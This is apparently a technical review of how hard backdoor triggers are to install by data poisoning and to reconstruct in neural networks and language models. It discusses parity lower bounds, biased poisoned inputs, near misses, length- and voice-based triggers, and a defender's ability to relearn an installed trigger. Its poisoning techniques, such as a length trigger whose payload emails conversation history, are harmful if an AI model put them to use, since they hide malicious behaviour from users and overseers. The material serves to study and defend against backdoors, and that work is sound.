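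Abbe and colleagues' lower bound applies to learning by correlational queries, which takes on the order of d^Leap queries in total on ±1 features. For normally distributed inputs they prove only d^(Leap/2). The bound covers gradient descent with noise added to exact averages, but they note that it does not cover online training, which uses one example per step. The exponents still agree, which is evidence for the conjecture, but no proof links the two.

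The leap matters only if the network's internal features can change. In lazy training, the weights stay so close to their starting values that the network acts as a weighted sum of fixed features. With d input features, such a method needs on the order of d^D examples to closely fit a function of degree D, the size of the largest product in its expansion. For the staircase on three of 1,000 features, that is a billion examples instead of about a thousand. This bound applies to squared error, though. A threshold on a weighted sum gives the right yes/no answer for a conjunction, so lazy training can still detect that trigger with far fewer examples.

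### Experiments on parities

Neural networks can learn small parities. Barak and colleagues trained 15 kinds of small network on parities of 2, 3 or 4 features among 10, 20 or 30, with batch sizes from 1 to 1,024, three types of random initial weights and three loss functions. In every combination, with at least one of four step sizes, the network reached perfect test accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 random trials. Results were similar for a simplified transformer, the architecture behind language models, but only when the batch contained at least 16 examples.

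In most of these runs the test error stayed near chance for a long time and then fell abruptly. Three results are evidence against the network having found the right weights by random search. Random search would sometimes succeed early, but in a million trials no run finished far ahead of the typical time. The time to success also depended heavily on the initial weights and little on which random examples followed. Finally, a random search through the weights would take time exponential in the total number of features, but the measured times grew as a power of that number, with an exponent that depended on k.

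Barak and colleagues attribute the success to hidden progress. The slightly larger gradient on the relevant features makes their weights grow throughout the plateau, although the loss hardly changes. For a simplified network that multiplies k weighted sums, they prove that when training takes very small steps, the error stays at or above 49% for almost all the time before convergence. A defender who measures the attack success rate of a parity-like trigger partway through training could therefore see no sign of the backdoor shortly before it appears.

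For an ordinary two-layer network, their theorem gives a constant number of steps for fixed k and accuracy, but each step uses a batch of d^O(k) examples. Kou, Chen, Gu and Kakade (2024) later reduced the number of examples to about d^(k−1) with sign stochastic gradient descent, which uses only the sign of each weight's gradient and moves the weight by a fixed amount. The number of neurons in their network grows exponentially with k but does not grow with d.

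These results may not hold for larger problems. There are only 27,405 ways to choose 4 features out of 30, far fewer than the 166 million triples in the running example, and Barak and colleagues saw training time grow more and more steeply with the number of features. *Pareto Frontiers in Deep Feature Learning* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2023) studied training on a fixed dataset and found that wider networks, and networks whose neurons start with only a few non-zero weights, learned parities from fewer examples. A wider network is more likely to have a neuron that starts with unusually large weights on the right features.

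### The loss function

When the label has more than two values, the choice of loss can change the exponent. *On the Complexity of Learning Sparse Functions with Statistical and Gradient Queries* (Joshi, Misiakiewicz and Srebro, 2024) defines a class of queries for each loss function, consisting of the gradients that the loss can produce for any differentiable model. With the squared loss, these queries are no more powerful than correlational queries for finding the relevant features, but with the absolute loss |F(x) − y|, they are as powerful as general statistical queries.

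One of their examples is the function

y = x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₄ + x₁x₃x₄ + x₂x₃x₄.

The target y has leap 3, so learning it with the squared loss takes on the order of d³ queries in total. With the absolute loss, the number falls to order d. The gradient of the absolute loss depends on whether the label is above or below the prediction, and y is 4 when all four features are present and at most 2 otherwise. At a prediction of 3, the gradient therefore separates the inputs with all four features from the rest, which turns the problem into learning a conjunction.

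Joshi and colleagues trained two-layer networks on a version of this function with random coefficients and 100, 300 or 500 features. The number of steps grew in proportion to the number of features with the absolute loss, and faster than that with the squared loss. The saving can be large for other functions too. *Learning sum of diverse features* (2024) reports that, for polynomials of a few hidden directions, standard gradient training succeeds with about d^(p−1) examples, where p is the lowest degree that carries a signal, while an algorithm that first transforms the labels needs only about d.

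Joshi and colleagues also prove that the exponents for general and correlational queries are equal when the label has two values. An attacker with a single fixed payload therefore cannot expect a different loss function to make a parity trigger much easier to learn. If the payload varied with the number of features present, its different versions could reveal features that a yes/no label does not.

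Their analysis also distinguishes the complexity of learning in one gradient step from that of learning in many. A learner that must fix all its queries in advance, roughly as in a single step, has to detect every feature through a product that has a non-zero correlation with the label. For the staircase x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ with the squared loss, the only such product containing x₃ is x₁x₂x₃, so the total complexity rises from order d to order d³. Low leap therefore helps only when each step can build on what earlier steps have found.

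### Rules about directions

A trigger rule may depend on a few weighted sums of many features instead of a few individual features. Statisticians call such a rule a multi-index model when the weights are unknown. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs in Learning Multi-Index Models via Harmonic Analysis* (Latourelle-Vigeant and Misiakiewicz, 2026) studies these models for inputs whose distribution is the same in every direction.

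The function can be expanded into components of increasing degree ℓ. In d dimensions, a learner that uses the component of degree ℓ, with signal strength s, needs about d^(ℓ/2)/s² examples and d^ℓ/s² units of running time. With ℓ = 3, d = 1,000 and a strong signal, that is about 32,000 examples and a billion units of time. Because the signal can shrink as d grows, the degree that needs the fewest examples may be higher than the degree that needs the least time. The leap therefore splits into two quantities, one for data and one for computation, and the bounds suggest that no algorithm can always minimise both.

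A staircase also helps here. In the function z₁ + z₁z₂z₃, where each zᵢ is the sign of an unknown weighted sum, a method that estimates z₁ first and then uses it to find the others needs only about d examples, compared with about d^(3/2) for one that looks for all three sums at once. Latourelle-Vigeant and Misiakiewicz construct algorithms that reach or nearly reach their bounds. The bounds apply to two restricted classes of algorithm, statistical-query methods and low-degree polynomial methods, and are only conjectured to extend to all efficient algorithms.

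### When the premises fail

All these limits assume noise in the gradient. An exact gradient from a single example reveals that example, because the gradient of an active ReLU neuron is a multiple of the entire input, and its sign depends on the label. A specially built network could store the examples in its weights and then perform Gaussian elimination on them.

For this reason, the variance bound of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues does not prove that stochastic gradient descent fails on parities, as *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) and *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) both point out. The 2018 paper already anticipated that initial weights chosen carefully, but without knowing the parity, would let gradient descent learn it in polynomial time. According to *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021), the outcome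 depends on how precise the gradients are relative to the batch size. With fine enough precision, a specially designed model can imitate any learning algorithm that works from samples, but with coarse precision it can do no more than a statistical-query learner.

Ordinary arithmetic is precise enough for this to matter in small cases. Single-precision numbers have 24 binary digits, and the gradient signal of a parity over random subsets of d features is about 2^(−d/2) of the gradient's size, so rounding alone would hide the signal only above roughly 48 features. For three features among 1,000, the signal is about 1/12,900 of the gradient's size, which is far larger than the rounding error, and the obstacle is the randomness of the sample. Still, an attacker who only supplies data cannot install the unusual architecture and initial weights that such an imitation requires. The conjecture about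 leap excludes these designs for the same reason, and nothing in the experiments suggests that standard networks arrive at them by chance.

Developers often pass over the same training set several times, whereas online training uses each example only once. Dandi and colleagues (2024), as described by Joshi and colleagues, showed that two steps of gradient descent on the same batch with the squared loss can do more than correlational queries allow. After the first step, the network's output on each example already depends on that example's label, so the second gradient contains a transformed version of the label. Transforming the label adds no power when labels take only two values, and Joshi and colleagues expect repeated passes on ordinary networks to remain within the limits of general statistical queries. For a yes/no rule, reusing examples therefore probably reduces the data needed but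 not the computation. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that reuse lowers the number of examples to about d^max(Leap/2, 1), which would be about 32,000 instead of a million for the parity of three features.

Even with unlimited reuse of examples, a standard network is unlikely to approach the theoretical minimum of 28. If its initial weights favour no direction, training treats the 1,000 features like any other set of perpendicular axes, so the network in effect has to learn parities along all possible axes. According to Joshi and colleagues, this takes at least on the order of d examples. Sparse initial weights combined with a penalty that keeps most weights at zero can remove this obstacle.

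The lower bound also assumes that the rule is chosen at random from a large family. The parity of all 1,000 features is a single known function, so the counting argument gives no lower bound for it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues mention that a suitable recurrent network, which reads its input one element at a time, can learn this full parity. But the lack of a lower bound doesn't guarantee that a network will learn it. Abbe and colleagues cite a proof that a network learns the full parity efficiently if its initial weights are random signs, but the same result is not known for normally distributed weights.

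Another assumption is that the learner receives only the final label. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested the effect of adding intermediate labels, using sets of k small images that each showed a line sloping up or down. The final label was the parity of the k slopes. When the training loss also rewarded the network for classifying each slope correctly, it learned much faster than with the parity label alone. As k grew, the network trained only on parity made no visible progress, even though it had 20,000 training steps and the other network had 2,500. The inputs need not be uniform either, since an attacker chooses the poisoned ones.

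The lower bound holds for any initial weights, including those of a pretrained model, as long as they contain no information about which triple the attacker will pick. But an attacker can choose the rule to suit the model. Suppose a pretrained network has 10,000 internal features, one of which already computes the parity of some three inputs. If the attacker picks that parity, the label correlates perfectly with a single feature, and about 40 examples should be enough by the estimate used for conjunctions. The pretrained network starts with no such advantage on a parity of three inputs that none of its features reflects.

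## How the choice of poisoned inputs makes a hard trigger learnable

The lower bounds for learning parities rely on inputs that don't reveal which features matter. An attacker who writes the poisoned inputs and knows the trigger rule can choose inputs on which individual features predict the payload, even if the rule is a parity.

### A conjunction of 20 features

Take 1,000 features as before, and a trigger rule that requires 20 of them. Only about one uniformly random input in a million has all 20, and the signal on each chosen feature is 2⁻²⁰, or 0.00000095. Now suppose the attacker adds examples with all 20 features present and the other 980 random, until these make up 0.1% of the training set. For a chosen feature, the average of V·xᵢ becomes

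0.001 · 1 + 0.999 · 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.001,

which is about 1,050 times larger. For the other 980 features the average is still zero.

About 20 poisoned examples are enough to single out the right features, because each chosen feature is present in all 20, while any given irrelevant feature has a one-in-a-million chance of being present in all of them. At a poison fraction of 0.1%, a training set of 20,000 examples contains 20 poisoned ones. Uniformly random data would need about 21 million examples to include 20 triggered ones.

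These counts are much lower than the earlier estimate of seven trillion examples because that estimate treats every example as a source of noise. At the start of training, an untriggered example has a label of zero and an output near zero, so it adds almost no noise. If the model must also learn an ordinary task, its errors on clean examples add some noise back. Even if every example adds noise, the poison reduces the number of examples needed from seven trillion to seven million.

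### A parity of three features

For the parity, code the label y as +1 on triggered inputs and −1 on the rest, so that y = x₁x₂x₃. Suppose the features are independent and each has the average value m, which means that it is present with probability (1 + m)/2. The covariance of the label with feature 1 is

average of x₁²x₂x₃ − (average of x₁x₂x₃)·(average of x₁) = m² − m³·m = m²(1 − m²).

For an irrelevant feature, both terms equal m⁴, so the covariance is zero. With balanced features, m = 0 and the chosen features also have zero covariance with the label. At m = 0.5, each feature is present in 75% of inputs and the covariance is 0.1875. Features 2 and 3 are both present or both absent in 62.5% of inputs, and in those inputs the label equals feature 1. By the estimate used for conjunctions, a few hundred examples are enough to find the three features, compared with about a million for balanced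 features.

The bias also lowers the leap. Write xᵢ = m + zᵢ, where zᵢ averages to zero. Then

y = m³ + m²(z₁ + z₂ + z₃) + m(z₁z₂ + z₁z₃ + z₂z₃) + z₁z₂z₃.

Each feature now has a term of its own, so the leap is 1 instead of 3.

For a parity of k features, the covariance is m^(k−1) − m^(k+1). It is largest at m² = (k − 1)/(k + 1), then shrinks because the features hardly vary. For 20 features, the maximum is about 0.037, reached when each feature is present in 97.6% of inputs. According to *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities*, the difference between relevant and irrelevant features remains when some labels are random.

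Clean examples do not carry the payload, so if the three features were common words, many clean inputs would satisfy the parity and contradict the poisoned examples. The attacker therefore needs features that are rare in clean data, and their rarity alone creates a bias. Suppose no clean example contains any of three words, while the poisoned examples contain every combination of them equally often and carry the payload only when the number of words is odd. Half of the inputs with word 1 then have the payload, but only a tiny share of the inputs without it do. A network can first learn to respond to any of the words and then learn the exceptions from the examples with two words.

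### Theorems about biased inputs

*Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (Daniely and Malach, 2020) proved that gradient descent can learn a parity of k features, for odd k, on a mixture of two kinds of inputs. Half of the inputs are uniformly random. In the other half, the k features are either all present or all absent, with equal probability, and the remaining features are random. There, the label equals each of the k features, so each has a correlation of ½ with the label over the whole mixture.

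After the first gradient step, some neurons have nearly equal weights on the k features and almost none on the others, so they respond to how many of the k features are present. The parity depends only on that number, so output weights exist that combine these neurons into the correct rule, and further gradient descent finds them.

The uniform half of the data prevents the network from learning an easier rule instead. For k = 3, the rule "at least two of the three features are present" gives the right label whenever all three are present or all three are absent, but it is right on only a quarter of uniform inputs.

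Daniely and Malach also proved that a linear classifier on fixed features cannot learn these parities unless the number of features or the size of the weights grows exponentially with k, so lazy training fails here. *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent* (2025) shows that learning by gradient descent under every possible input distribution amounts, on average, to combining random fixed features.

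The guarantee for gradient descent applies only to enormous problems. For a network with 2q neurons and n input features, the error bound includes the terms k⁸/√q and qk/√n. With k = 3 and all constants equal to 1, both terms are below 1 only if n exceeds 10¹⁶.

Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023), in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, studied datasets in which only a share ρ of the examples is biased and the rest are uniform. They compared training in random order with a curriculum that starts with only the biased examples and then uses the whole dataset. With the curriculum, a two-layer network learns a parity of any fixed number of features in d steps, up to logarithmic factors.

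When the examples are in random order, the uniform ones can obscure the signal from the biased ones. Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi prove that fully connected networks of similar size, trained with noisy gradients, need more steps than that for parities of at least six features when the fraction of biased examples, ρ, is below about d⁻³, where d is the number of features. With 1,000 features, the proof applies only if fewer than about one example in a billion is biased.

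The experiments cover more realistic shares of biased inputs. The target was a parity of five features among 100, and each feature was present in 99% of the biased inputs. At the smallest shares, training in random order needed a million examples, which was also enough with no biased inputs. The curriculum saved more examples at ρ = 1% than at any other share tested. At ρ = 50%, it increased the number of training steps. For sums of several products, it mostly helped the network learn the product with the fewest features.

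An attacker who supplies only data usually cannot control the order in which the model trains on it, but can often supply enough biased examples to make up a large share of the examples that contain the trigger's features. If a developer trains in stages, poison in an early stage could also prepare the model for poison in a later one.

The attacker must choose the bias more carefully for some rules than for others. *Low-dimensional Functions are Efficiently Learnable under Randomly Biased Distributions* (2025) shows that randomly shifting the inputs makes most functions of one hidden weighted sum learnable with about d examples. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) finds that gradients carry little information about parities and high-frequency functions without a carefully tuned input distribution. As evidence that tuning works, it cites recent attacks on learning with errors,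 a cryptographic problem closely related to Kaneko's secret weighted sum. Those attacks could also derive favourable examples from ordinary ones.

Biased inputs don't always help. *Data Shifts Hurt CoT* (2025) shows that a one-layer transformer can learn a parity on unbalanced inputs in a single gradient update. But when the training examples also include intermediate steps, shifting the inputs further from uniform always makes training worse. Training with these steps also works only if the share of corrupted examples is at most on the order of 1/k.

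An attacker may train the model on specially chosen inputs and later trigger the backdoor with different ones. According to *Learning through Internalization* (2026), Medvedev and colleagues (2026) use the term "positive distribution shift" for a change in the training distribution that makes a target easier to learn, including changes made with knowledge of the target. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (2025) shows that a class of functions can be learnable under some training distribution but not when the training and test distributions are the same. Kaneko's definition of poisoning lets the attacker choose the distribution with knowledge of the trigger rule, but requires training and evaluation to share it, so it does not cover an attacker who switches inputs.

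### When a simpler rule fits the poison

Poisoned inputs can reveal the right features and still leave the rule undetermined. In the example with 20 features, a rule that requires only 15 of them fits the training data almost as well as the full rule. A uniformly random clean input contains those 15 with a probability of one in 32,768, so a training set of 20,000 examples has fewer than one such input on average. When the features are rare words in ordinary text, even one or two of them may be enough to separate the poisoned examples from the clean ones.

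The same can happen to a parity. If features 1 and 2 are always both present or both absent in the training inputs, then x₁x₂ = 1 and the parity x₁x₂x₃ equals x₃. A model that uses only feature 3 fits the training data perfectly but is wrong on every input that contains exactly one of features 1 and 2. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023) finds that when some inputs are missing from training, networks tend towards the lowest-degree function that fits the inputs they have seen, which in this example is x₃.

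Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, found an unintended rule of this kind. He trained a small language model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, to classify prompts as harmless or as attempts to inject malicious instructions. He used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The trigger was a citation of a specific section of one RFC, an internet standards document. With 25 poisoned examples, the attack success rate was 100%.

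Lelle then tried 42 other phrases in place of the trigger. Citations of any RFC activated the backdoor 96% of the time on average, but citations of other standards series with the same structure did so only 17% of the time, so the model had learned something close to "cites an RFC". Llama 3.2 1B learned a different rule from the same trigger, though Lelle trained only a few Llama models. Phrases that began with the trigger's first word, a common preposition, activated the backdoor 90% of the time, and other phrases did so 5% of the time. With a longer trigger made of common words, Qwen learned a combination of several words, and none of the other categories of phrases activated the backdoor.

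A partial trigger may also work only some of the time. In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024), a three-word phrase gave an attack success rate of 99.2% on film reviews. One of its words alone gave 20.9%, some of which may be ordinary classification errors. The poisoned examples made up 5% of the data and kept their correct labels. Keeping more words of a trigger generally raised the success rate. In image networks, by contrast, part of a trigger is often quite effective, according to the study.

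### Near misses

The negative examples described earlier resemble triggered inputs but keep the normal output, so they contradict the simpler rules that would otherwise fit the poisoned data.

Huang and colleagues count 2ⁿ − 2 ways to include some but not all of n trigger words when each word has a fixed place. That is six combinations for three words and more than a million for 20. With 20 words, the attacker may need only the 20 combinations that leave out one word. If a model adds up the evidence from each word, these inputs are the hardest to reject, and a model that rejects them will usually reject inputs with fewer trigger words.

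Near misses weaken the signal on single features, but only moderately. Suppose half of the poisoned set has all k features and the payload, and the other half lacks one feature chosen at random and has the normal output. With labels of ±1, the covariance of a chosen feature with the label within this set is

½·1 − ½·(1 − 2/k) = 1/k.

For k = 20, the signal is 0.05, far above the 2⁻²⁰ in uniform data. The attacker can therefore make the rule more precise and still give gradient descent a clear signal, but this requires more poisoned examples.

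Common combinations of words may need fewer near misses than this suggests. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, adding a second trigger word lowered the false trigger rate to between 0.2% and 0.3%, which accounted for most of the drop seen with longer triggers. But ordinary queries seldom contain a combination of trigger words, so this test does not measure how often a deliberately incomplete trigger would activate the backdoor.

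Near misses are also useful for triggers based on meaning. To test a detection method, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trains backdoors into language models with conditions such as a user showing acute emotional vulnerability. About half of the training examples for each backdoor meet the condition and have the payload as the response. The rest are near misses, which are similar in meaning but have ordinary helpful responses. For one condition, overt racism in the user's prompt, the payload still became gradually more likely as prompts became more racist.

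### Features the model already has

Whether a rule is sparse depends on which features one counts. A rule about writing style may depend on thousands of characters, none of which is informative on its own, but it depends on only one feature if a pretrained model already has a neuron that responds to the style.

A date rule works similarly. "The year is 2024 or later" is a complicated condition on individual digits, but it needs only one threshold if the model represents the year as a quantity. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026) describes two earlier date- or time-based backdoors. One depended on the stated year, and the other kept a tool-using model's malicious behaviour dormant until a specified time. To recognise that an input describes an event after the end of its training data, a model would need a more abstract feature, such as a representation of which events that data covered.

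A trigger's learnability depends on the features the model can use, not the ones a person would name. In Lelle's experiments, two pretrained models given the same citation as a trigger relied on different words in it. If an attacker designs a trigger around a human concept such as "a formal citation", the model may therefore learn a different rule.

### Input length as a trigger

*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) used the length of an input as the trigger. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and need information about token positions to distinguish one word order from another. The trigger was a token count that reached a threshold, fell within a range, or equaled one exact value. The poisoned examples were coherent texts of the right length, paired with the attacker's output, and contained no special words.

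Wen and colleagues fine-tuned four open language models with about 4 to 7 billion parameters. In the main experiment, the models were trained to sort news articles into four topics, using 3,000 clean examples and 300 poisoned ones. The attack success rate exceeded 96% for every model and all three kinds of rule. With only 90 poisoned examples, it averaged 91.4%, with a reported spread of 8.5 percentage points. A clean model chose the attacker's topic about 25% of the time.

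To find out which signal the model used, they changed the position information in a Gemma model with a threshold of 90 tokens. On texts of 30 to 60 tokens, the model gave the attacker's topic 24% of the time. Doubling the distances between token positions raised this to 82% on the same texts, and tripling them raised it to 100%. Shifting all positions by an equal amount made no difference, nor did adding empty tokens that the model ignores. The backdoor therefore depended on the relative positions of the tokens.

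They also trained simple classifiers to predict text length from the model's internal activations. This was easy in the early layers of both clean and backdoored models. In the later layers, the length signal weakened in the clean model, but in the backdoored model it still separated long texts from short ones perfectly at the last layer. Fine-tuning therefore only had to preserve an existing length signal up to the output.

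In another attack, the payload was a copy of the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before the user's message. The model learned a soft boundary around the 64-token threshold, producing the payload on 15% of inputs with 60 tokens, 55% of those with 63, and all of those with 67. It copied system prompts it had never seen in training and could also copy most random strings.

Near misses sharpened the boundary but could reduce the attack success rate. Wen and colleagues also used a trigger that combined a length threshold with a rare token. When each kind of example was equally common, the model sometimes responded to the token even when the text was too short. Adding more near misses close to the length threshold largely corrected this.

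Clean texts whose length matches the trigger can weaken the backdoor. After Wen and colleagues added 100 such texts with correct labels, the attack success rate was 78% when the trigger was an exact length, 87% for a range and 95% for a threshold. A threshold covers more lengths, so the model can combine evidence from a wider set of poisoned examples.

A length trigger can also activate without any action by the attacker. In a simulation of long conversations, the payload was a command to email the conversation history. The model produced the command in 1% of conversations shorter than 500 tokens and in 78% of the longer conversations, those with at least 700 tokens. In 75% of the longer conversations, of which there were only 32, the message also contained the correct history, judged by its first 30 tokens.

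Wen and colleagues tested whether the backdoor that copies the system prompt would persist by taking a model trained on programming tasks with that backdoor and fine-tuning it on news classification. The attack success rate fell to about 40%. Accuracy on the news task was 91.6%, almost the same as for a model that never had the backdoor. This experiment did not use the model from the 90-example poisoning experiment, so it does not show how well that backdoor would survive.

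### Strengthening a weak feature

If a model represents the trigger's feature only weakly, an attacker who controls training can first strengthen that representation. *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) uses a particular person's voice as the trigger for speech-recognition models. Such models learn to transcribe the same words the same way whoever is speaking, so the speaker's identity is of little use for the task.

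In the first phase, Krčo and colleagues trained the models to distinguish 251 speakers while continuing to transcribe speech. In the second phase, they paired recordings of the target person with the attacker's output and recordings of other speakers with correct transcripts. Only two of the 20 minutes of target audio were real, and a voice-cloning program generated the rest. On new real recordings of the target, the attack success rate was 90.2% for Whisper-medium and 97.0% for Parakeet. The false trigger rates on other speakers were 1.7% and 0%.

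Without the first phase, training for the same number of steps still taught the models a fixed payload, but the backdoor was less selective, and it was less reliable when the payload depended on what the person said. The first phase made the speaker's identity easier to read from the models' internal activations, which supports the explanation that this phase prepared a feature for the second. The attack requires control over the stages of fine-tuning, so the results are weaker evidence about attackers who can only contribute data.

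The backdoor was less selective in models that combine speech and language. For two versions of Qwen2.5-Omni, the false trigger rate was 3.8% on other speakers from the same collection as the training voices, but 26% and 19% on a different speech collection. The models had probably learned a rule that also covered some property of the recordings in the second collection. A false trigger rate therefore applies only to the kind of inputs used to measure it.

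### Triggers outside the training data

A model can learn a rule that covers triggers absent from its training examples, as with the RFC citations. This can also happen without an attacker. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) examines models that developers train with a system prompt asking for an unwanted trait, so that the trait will not appear without the prompt. The training prompt can then act as a trigger, and similar prompts may too.

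The study measures this by taking the increase in the trait when a test prompt replaces a neutral one, then subtracting the corresponding increase in the original model, before fine-tuning. In one experiment on poetic style, the fine-tuned models showed a mild backdoor under prompts close to the training topic, but the original model already used more poetic language under those prompts.

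## Whether a trigger can be easy to install and impossible to reconstruct

In a digital signature scheme, anyone can check a signature, but only the holder of a secret key can create one. A backdoor that worked similarly would be very hard to defend against, because the attacker could make new triggers at will, while a defender who had seen thousands of old ones still could not recognise the next. Kaneko argues that an attacker cannot achieve this by poisoning labels, because the model has to learn a trigger rule for training to install it, and a defender can learn the rule in the same way.

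### Installation as learning

The argument covers only attacks in which the attacker chooses an input distribution D, which may depend on the trigger rule V, draws a sample from it and labels each input x with V(x). For a language model, the label determines whether the training response is the payload or an ordinary answer. Nothing else in the training run may depend on V, so the network design, initial weights, step size and random numbers must be the same for every rule. Training must finish in polynomial time, and the defender knows the training procedure but not V.

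Installation succeeds if the payload appears on almost all fresh triggered inputs from D and on few untriggered ones. Let ε₁ be the share of triggered inputs on which the payload fails to appear, and ε₀ be the share of untriggered inputs on which it appears. There must also be a quick test B of whether the payload has appeared. In Kaneko's experiments the payload is a fixed sentence, so B only compares the output with that sentence.

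Call the poisoned sample S. Training on S and then applying the test gives a yes/no rule,

h(x) = B(Train(S), x),

and the share of inputs on which h is wrong is at most

ε₁·P(V(x) = 1) + ε₀·P(V(x) = 0).

If half the inputs are triggered, the attack success rate is 95%, and the false trigger rate is 2%, then h is wrong on 3.5% of inputs. The attacker's training procedure produces h from labelled examples in polynomial time, so it is an efficient learner for V. A defender with a sample of the same size from D can run the same procedure and is just as likely to get an accurate rule.

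If poisoning can install a rule, a defender can reconstruct it from no more labelled examples than the attacker used. If no efficient algorithm can learn a rule from examples drawn from D, no efficient training run can install it, because a successful run would be such an algorithm. Kaneko's definition of a cryptographic advantage requires only that efficient defenders almost always fail to find a rule whose error is below some constant, such as 10%. Cryptographers usually require much more, namely that nobody can distinguish the secret function from random coin tosses. Even the weaker advantage is impossible here, so the stronger one is too.

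This result holds regardless of how the inputs are chosen. An attacker can make a parity learnable by biasing the poisoned inputs, but the bias makes it equally learnable for a defender with labelled examples from the same distribution.

A secret key does not help the attacker either. If the key is in the prompt, a defender with white-box access can read it. If it is in the weights, it can only have got there through the labels, so the same argument applies. Kaneko extends the result to poisoned preference data, as long as the attacker can compute the preference pairs efficiently from labelled examples.

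### Attackers and defenders with equal data

Kaneko tested the prediction on four open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The two rules described earlier, one about a secret position and one about a secret weighted sum, have the same form. Each input is a sequence of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023, and

V(x) = 1 if (w₁x₁ + … + w₁₆x₁₆) mod 1,024 ≥ 512.

For the easy rule, one weight is 1 and the others are 0. For the hard rule, all 16 weights are random.

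The defender received as many labelled sequences as the attacker used and fine-tuned the same base model to answer "yes" or "no". This differs slightly from the proof, in which the defender repeats the attacker's training exactly. With 10,000 triggered examples, the accuracies were as follows, where 0.50 is chance:

| Model | Easy rule: attacker | Easy rule: defender | Hard rule: attacker | Hard rule: defender | Hard rule: attacker, on training examples |
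|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.87 |

With more triggered examples, the defender's accuracy rose along with the attacker's for the easy rule but stayed at chance for the hard one. Both rules depended on a secret, so secrecy alone did not prevent reconstruction.

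The hard rule is a small instance of learning with rounding, a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable for much longer sequences. With only 16 numbers, the experiment tests what gradient descent can learn, not what the best possible algorithm could. Gradient descent faces the obstacle that the statistical-query bounds describe.

The easy rule shows that gradient descent can need far more examples than the best algorithm. A program could check the 16 positions one by one. Each random example rules out a given wrong position with probability one half, so after ten examples the chance that any wrong position remains is below 1.5%. The attacker's models reached accuracies of only 0.68 to 0.83 with 1,000 triggered examples. A defender who guesses the form of the rule may therefore need far less data than the attacker did.

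In another experiment, the trigger was a set of k strings that all had to appear in the input, with k from 1 to 10. Some untriggered examples contained up to k − 1 of the strings. Kaneko trained attackers and defenders on 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 or 10,000 examples and recorded the smallest number that brought the error to 5%. Both numbers grew with k. For every k, the medians over five runs were equal or one step apart (roughly a factor of three), and the attacker never needed more examples than the defender. The experiment could not have detected a difference smaller than one step.

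The same pattern held for three published attacks whose triggers are harder to list. Hidden Killer uses a sentence structure as the trigger, StyleBkd a writing style, and BITE a statistical pattern across many words. The averages over the four models, again with 10,000 triggered examples, were:

| Trigger | Attack success rate | False trigger rate | Attacker accuracy | Defender accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
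| Sentence structure | 84% | 12% | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Writing style | 76% | 18% | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Word statistics | 89% | 9% | 0.90 | 0.88 |

These attacks were designed to evade particular detectors, but this did not protect them against a defender with enough labelled examples. The high false trigger rates are a separate weakness, because a payload that appears on one in six untriggered inputs would soon be noticed.

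### Where the premises can fail

The theorem assumes the defender has labelled examples from the attacker's own distribution. In practice, a defender starts with a model and perhaps a few suspicious outputs. Kaneko accepts that white-box access does not by itself supply representative triggers and that an attacker can make them rare or obscure. If one input in 100,000 contains a trigger, a defender who labels ordinary traffic must go through about a billion inputs to collect 10,000 such inputs, which the attacker can write directly.

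For the conjunctions, Kaneko also tried a defender without this help. The defender used Piccolo, an existing trigger-inversion method, to propose inputs and labelled them from the poisoned model's output. With one or two strings, this worked as well as true labels. With three to eight, the defender needed about one step more data, and with ten, most runs had not reached 5% error at 10,000 examples. Labelling was simple because these poisoned models had a fixed payload that was easy to recognise.

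The formal definition of reconstruction limits only the defender's overall error, so when triggers are rare, a rule that never counts an input as triggered can satisfy it, as with the conjunction of three features. This problem did not arise in the experiment with the secret weights, where half of all sequences were triggers. For a rare trigger, the useful guarantee is the one that bounds ε₁ and ε₀ separately, which a defender gets by repeating the attacker's training.

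Another premise of the theorem is that the attacker trains the backdoor and later uses it on inputs from the same distribution. Suppose instead that the attacker teaches a parity of three features with Daniely and Malach's mixture of biased and uniform inputs, and later sends only uniform ones. A model that errs on 1% of the mixture errs on at most 2% of the uniform half, so the backdoor works. A defender who collects labelled examples from the attack sees only uniform inputs, and with 1,000 features, gradient descent needs on the order of a million of those to learn the parity. This gives the attacker the kind of advantage the theorem rules out, at least over a defender who relies on gradient descent.

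This advantage disappears if the defender can also run the model. The defender takes one input, switches each of the 1,000 features in turn and checks whether the payload appears or disappears. Only the three features in the parity change the result. Repeating the test on a few more inputs corrects for the model's occasional errors.

The theorem concerns only success on fresh triggers, so it does not apply to memorised ones. An attacker who poisoned a model with the hard rule and kept a list of the training triggers could still use many of them. A defender who discovered a hundred of these triggers would learn nothing about the rest, because no learned rule connects them. However, the attacker needs at least one poisoned example per trigger and can never use a trigger that was not in the data.

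Recognising triggers is also different from producing them, and Kaneko's theorem concerns a defender who wants to recognise them. In a signature scheme, anyone can check a signature because the checking rule is public, but forging one is hard. If a trigger were based on such a scheme, a defender could know the whole trigger rule and still be unable to construct an input that satisfies it. The theorem does not rule out a poisoned backdoor of this kind, though nobody has shown that gradient descent can learn a signature check from examples.

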